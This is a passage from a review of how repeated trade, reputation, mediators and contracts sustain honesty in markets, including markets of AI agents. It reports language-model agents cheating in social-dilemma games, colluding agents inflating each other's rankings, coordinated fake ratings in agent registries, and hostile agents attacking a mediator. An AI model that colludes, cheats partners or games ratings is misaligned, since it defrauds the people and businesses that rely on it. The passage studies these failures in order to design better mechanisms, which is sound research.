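Without that initial doubt, a buyer may tolerate some cheating. Suppose the data-cleaning buyer returns with probability 0.7, pays a fee of 1 and could get the work from a completely reliable supplier for 11 instead of 10. Jurca and Faltings's formula then allows equilibria in which the seller cheats in up to 9.5 per cent of trades and the buyer confirms its false reports. A buyer with better alternatives has to tolerate less cheating.

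Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that the scheme penalizes honest mistakes. If a file gets lost on its way to the buyer, the seller and buyer contradict each other and both lose their fees, even though both reported honestly. The scheme also works only if the seller cannot bribe the buyer and a bad report already costs the seller more than it gains by cheating. It therefore makes reports more reliable only in markets where reputation already deters cheating.

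Sellers can also reward honest raters directly. *Leveraging a Social Network of Trust for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces* (Zhang, Cohen and Larson) describes a scheme in which each buyer takes advice from other buyers whose past ratings agreed with its own experience. A buyer has high standing if many others rely on it, especially others of high standing. Sellers offer such buyers better terms because satisfying them brings in more future business.

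Zhang and colleagues simulated 90 buyers and nine sellers over 30 days. Buyers that never gave unfair ratings made the most profit, but only slightly more than those whose ratings were unfair 40 per cent of the time. The researchers say the difference was small because no buyer made more than 30 purchases.

In another test, with 90 sellers, dishonest sellers earned more than honest ones when 30 could bid for each order, and less when only six could. This fits the theory that sellers need a profit margin to stay honest. In the simplest version of the model, the winning seller's margin is the surplus from the trade divided by the number of bidders. A seller with a δ of 0.9 needs a margin of at least 0.67 to stay honest. For the data-cleaning job, the margin would be 9/30 = 0.3 with 30 bidders and 9/6 = 1.5 with six.

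Sellers in this scheme know which buyers have influence, so a seller could serve those buyers well and cheat everyone else. The influential buyers' ratings would then be true but of little use to others. A rater's standing also depends on agreement with other raters, so a rater benefits from honesty only if enough of the others are honest. Zhang and colleagues expect their system to shut out colluding buyers but left testing this to future work.

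### Ratings on eBay and Amazon

People rate each other more often than the public-good argument predicts. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999, more than half of which received feedback. What people write is less reliable, and *Engineering Trust* (2013), by Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels, examines why. Buyers and sellers on eBay could see each other's rating before giving their own, so a seller could wait and respond to a complaint by leaving one about the buyer. Buyers who feared this had reason to say nothing. In the paper's laboratory markets, changing how feedback flows between traders made the feedback more accurate and trade more efficient. One such change is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers.

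Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) that the median eBay seller had 100 per cent positive feedback. They reasoned that disappointed buyers often leave no rating, so they divided each seller's positive ratings by its total transactions instead of its total ratings. A seller with 1,000 sales and 600 ratings, 99 per cent of them positive, scores 59 per cent. A seller with the same sales and the same share of positive ratings, but only 400 ratings, scores 40 per cent. In a large experiment on eBay, buyers whose search results favoured high-scoring sellers were more likely to return to the site. The method might not work for software agents, which may leave no rating only because their owners never told them to.

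Sellers also buy favorable reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and post a five-star review in exchange for a refund. The products' ratings and sales rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that the fake reviews had misled real customers. Requiring proof of purchase does not prevent this fraud, because the reviewers really did buy the product.

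### Ratings between AI agents

Ratings between AI agents are in a worse state. In the ERC-8004 registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, at least 98.7 per cent of the feedback on each of three blockchains had no evidence of a payment or a task attached. On Base, which had most of the ratings, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that a typical payment to an agent requires. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted an average of 387 ratings each.

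Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that might belong to one party by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping reviewers with a common source. A common source is evidence of coordination but not proof, since strangers can receive their first funds from the same service. The lack of payments also suggests coordination, but neither finding shows how AI agents would rate partners they had actually traded with.

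Even honest ratings in these registries can be hard to interpret, because reviewers use different scales. Some Ethereum ratings labeled "review" appear to use a scale of 0 to 5, and others a scale of 0 to 100. A buyer that averages them would treat a top rating of 5 as 5 out of 100.

One alternative is to infer ratings from payments, which agents make anyway. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million, to rate sellers for each buyer by how closely payments connect them to sellers and buyers it already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. The researchers work for Circle, which issues a digital currency, so an independent test would be useful. Payments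 also show less than reports, because a cheated buyer has paid too, and only whether it returns shows what it thought of the work.

Colluding agents can abuse a ranking that counts activity regardless of its source. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated groups of five to ten colluding agents that mostly used each other's services. Of the ranking methods tested, one based only on usage gave these groups the most weight, while one that also included competence, speed, cost and risk gave them substantially less. The broader ranking helps only if the market can measure competence without relying on the colluding agents' reports.

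Raters built on the same model could cause similar problems without meaning to collude. Peer prediction assumes that buyers make their mistakes independently, and shared mistakes make their agreement less informative, as with committees of evaluators. If two raters run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the second report adds nothing to the first. Yet under simple matching they earn 1 per report, while independent raters earn 0.68 in the case where good and bad programs are equally common.

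Subtracting agreement on different programs doesn't solve this. The two copies would earn 0.5 each, like raters that had agreed on their answers in advance, and they would earn the same if they judged programs by something irrelevant, such as the length of the documentation. A market could reduce the problem by comparing each report only with reports from agents that run on other models. But it would have to know which model each agent runs on, which an ERC-8004 registration does not establish. Different models can also share some mistakes.

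## How the mechanisms compare in tests with language-model agents

Most experiments so far have tested one remedy at a time, with different games, models and instructions, so they can't show which remedy works best. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated trade, reputation, mediators and contracts under the same conditions. Ng and Shen's simulated market adds a harder test, in which hostile agents join during trading.

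### Four games and six models

Tewolde and colleagues used four games in which private gain conflicts with the common good:

- A prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the file swap.
- A public goods game for three players. Each player keeps 1 unit or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back only half of what it puts in.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge 2.
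- A trust game, which is the closest of the four to the prepaid trade. If the first player invests fully, there is 20 to divide, and the second player either shares it equally or keeps it all. If the first player holds back, the total is only 8. The two choose at the same time.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0". The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

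Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and saw their last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met random new partners every round and saw a record of those partners' recent games. A fuller version of the record also showed what the partners' earlier partners had done, and so on. For mediators and contracts, the players first proposed designs and voted on them. A contract attached a payment to each action and took effect only if everyone signed.

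### What each mechanism can achieve in theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the single game does, each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those better payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round, and for reputation it requires the fuller record.

In all the proofs, the players fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. When the game is repeated, this is grim trigger. The mediator follows the same kind of rule as in the file swap. Under the contract, a player that keeps the agreement collects a sum *M* from each of the others. In the file swap, *M* must be above 1, like the breach penalty, and the payments cancel out if both players keep the agreement.

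Under reputation, a player loses its good standing only if it breaks the agreement when all its partners are in good standing. To apply this rule, players must know about their partners' earlier partners, so the proof requires the fuller record, with no limit on its length. For records of only a few rounds, like those in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, in which the threats need not be credible.

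As with the folk theorem, everyone cheating is still an equilibrium, so the result can't predict what the models will do.

### Which mechanisms worked

The table shows the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
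| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, shorter record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

In the first two games, these figures equal the percentage of cooperative moves. In the trust game, they show only how often the first player invested, because an investment makes the total 20 whether or not the second player shares it. In repeated games, first players would probably have stopped investing if their partners had kept everything, but the averages can't confirm this.

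Without a mechanism, the five newer models cheated almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

Contracts did best overall, and their lead over mediators came mostly from the public goods game. Repeated play worked poorly in that game, perhaps because a player that punishes one cheat by withholding contributions also hurts the third player. Mediators did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their moves over to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

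The averages also don't show which models gained. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude earned about 0.85, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's figure is very uncertain, but a contract can raise the total while leaving a generous signatory worse off.

The models were fairly good at designing rules. In most settings, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, so one competent designer was often enough. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write. Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

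### Why reputation did badly

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77 per cent to about 40 per cent when partners kept changing. If a partner had cheated in the previous round, the models cheated in return 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so an agent that expects this has little reason to build a good record.

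The models could cooperate under reputation when nobody had a reason to cheat. In a fifth game, the stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the players only need to settle on it. In that game, the models earned 4.96 out of a possible 5 with the shorter reputation record, compared with 4.33 under contracts.

The models did worse with the fuller record, even though it lets an agent tell justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. They cite *The Memory Curse* (2026), which argues that longer recall makes language-model agents less inclined to cooperate.

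The evidence supports the claim that extra history did not reliably help, but not that it generally does harm. Almost two thirds of the difference between the two records came from the trust game. The researchers also ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of record length and chance of another round, and the fuller record did better in two of them.

With the shorter record, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 54 to 32 per cent. This is also puzzling, because a longer future should make a good record more valuable. Under repetition, the same change made little difference.

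GPT-5.2 classified the reasons the models gave for their choices. Self-interest and equilibrium reasoning were the most common reasons under every mechanism, so the models often cooperated to increase their own payoffs. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, more than under any other mechanism. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation. The stated reasons may not have produced the choices, but they were consistent with how the models played.

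### What happens when owners copy the most profitable model

Tewolde and colleagues imitated a market in which owners switch to agents that earn more. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of models that earned more than the others. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7 to 2 on the same scale. It rose from 59 to 99 under repetition and to about 100 under mediators and contracts. The researchers could not run this calculation for reputation, because its payoffs don't come from fixed pairings of models.

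With a mechanism in place, the models that cheated or failed to use it earned less and became a smaller share of the agents, so competition between owners need not favour cheats. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-highest earnings to the second-lowest as the mix of models changed.

But the calculation only changes the shares of six existing models. In a real market, owners could also build new agents to exploit whichever model became common.

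### A market with hostile agents

Ng and Shen tested a wider range of mechanisms in their market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit of the other two goods it consumed, so it had to trade. It could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

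The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. A total of 16 agents that always cheated joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150. The table gives the average utility that the original agents earned.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of neighbours, with reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
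| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

In the market, the mediator did best, but contracts did worse than communication alone, whereas in *CoopEval* they did better. Contracts worked differently in the two studies. In *CoopEval*, a signed contract changed the payoffs of a single move. In the market, agents had to negotiate a contract for each trade and could break it by paying a penalty of 6. They broke 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due. The penalty was the same for any size of trade, so an agent that withheld three units and swapped them elsewhere for goods worth 9 would still profit after paying it.

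Negotiation also slowed trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with communication only. They used the mediator, which required a single step and charged no fee, for 58 per cent of their trades.

"Communication only" is a misleading name for the baseline. Its agents could see their full record with each partner and warn the whole market about cheats, so it already included repeated trade and gossip. This may be why the reputation score added nothing.

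Ng and Shen say paid punishment did poorly because agents left the cost of punishing to others, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the agents should have earned about as much as in the baseline, but they earned 40 per cent less even before the first hostile agent arrived. They may have spent heavily on punishing each other, or the runs may have differed by chance. It is also odd that victims rarely complained to the adjudicator, since a valid complaint cost 1 and brought the victim 3.

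Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed cheats with hostile language-model agents and tested six versions against the mediator. The strongest reduced the original agents' utility by 13.3 per cent, from 1,556 to 1,350. Utility stayed positive in every round, and Ng and Shen conclude that an attack can weaken the mechanism but not make it fail.

However, Ng and Shen define robustness relative to a market that has no mechanism and faces the same attack, and ran these attacks only on the mediator. They also ran each version only once. The weakest version raised the original agents' utility by 14 per cent, which they attribute to the extra trade it brought. If some of that rise was due to chance, some of the 13.3 per cent loss could be too.

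### Reputation with a choice of partners

In the market, reputation scores did better when agents could also drop neighbours and seek new ones. The same combination did very well in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). In its system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of itself and every partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to stay connected to each partner and can pass on gossip.

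The researchers ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some with selfish preferences and some with prosocial ones, in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and investments in which the recipient could break its promise to share the returns. The table gives cooperation rates, as percentages, for the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
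|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Without reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Without either | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Cooperative agents formed close groups and cut off agents with bad reputations. Gossip made little difference, perhaps because about 90 per cent of it was praise, which does little to warn others about cheats.

The contrast with *CoopEval* suggests that records work better when agents can use them to avoid a partner, as the theory of records also implies.

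But Ren and colleagues did not test reputation without a choice of partners, so they can't show how much that choice contributed. Some of their agents were prosocial from the start, and asking an agent to assess its own reputation may encourage good behaviour. *CoopEval* used different models and told all of them to be selfish. A direct test would keep the agents and records the same and change only whether agents could refuse a partner.

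### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

If cheating is profitable in a single game, a model that reasons better might cheat more. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent and was shared equally. They also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other.

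| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all gave less than the other four models. In explaining its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design gave 18.3 on average. They enforced cooperation mostly by punishing each other, whereas every model used rewards more than punishments.

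However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, although the researchers ran the high setting and o1-preview only once each. *CoopEval* offers a cleaner comparison because it tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions nearly always cheated without a mechanism and did well with mediators and contracts. So the difference that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in early 2025 did not appear in this newer model.

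The instructions differed too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, so their results show what the models did by default. *CoopEval* told its models to maximise their own points. Its results are more relevant to an owner who wants profit, because a model that reasons well enough to cheat in a single game can also work out when a mechanism makes cheating unprofitable.

### What the simulators made easy

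In both comparisons, the simulator carried out mediators' moves and collected contract payments without error. This is realistic for payments and file swaps, but not for work such as data cleaning, which somebody has to judge.

Errors of judgement could change the ranking. Suppose a checker in the file swap catches 30 per cent of worthless files and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of genuine ones. To deter cheating, the penalty for a rejected file must be at least 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5, but a cheat has only 3 at the end of the swap. In *CoopEval*, agents could promise and pay any number of points, so this limit did not apply.

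Reputation came last among the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, although it also had advantages in the test: agents could not change their names, and the records of their actions were true. In real markets, agents can easily change names and some reports are false. These problems would make reputation even less effective, unless being able to choose partners makes up for them.

The agents also had only points at stake, and no owners who could lose money, replace them or change their instructions during a contract. Given these limits, the tests support mediators and enforceable contracts mainly for actions that a program can carry out or verify. They provide much less evidence about work whose quality is hard to judge.

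### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would give every mechanism the same evidence. Sellers could clean data sets in which researchers had planted errors, so the researchers would know the quality of every delivery. Traders would see only the result of a check that catches half of bad work and wrongly rejects a tenth of good work.

Under repeated trade, only the buyer would see this result. Under reputation, it would go on the seller's record. Under escrow, it would determine who gets the money, and under a contract with a deposit, whether the seller loses the deposit. Because the evidence would be equally good under every mechanism, any difference between them would come from how agents use it.

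In theory, with these error rates, an honest seller keeps at most 2.5 of the 4 it earns per trade, whether it risks a deposit or its reputation. Since the incentives are about the same, if language-model sellers behaved much better under one mechanism than the other, it would probably be because of how they understand the mechanism.

The researchers would then vary the price of a new identity and whether buyers can refuse a seller. Cheap identities should weaken reputation but not deposits. Some sellers would be simple programs that calculate the most profitable action, to separate the effect of the incentives from the models' mistakes. The rest would be current models from several developers, some told to maximise profit and some given no goal.

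Each condition would need many runs, with its operating costs subtracted from the traders' earnings. Buyers' and sellers' earnings should be reported separately, because the total can be the same whether the seller shares the gains or takes them all.
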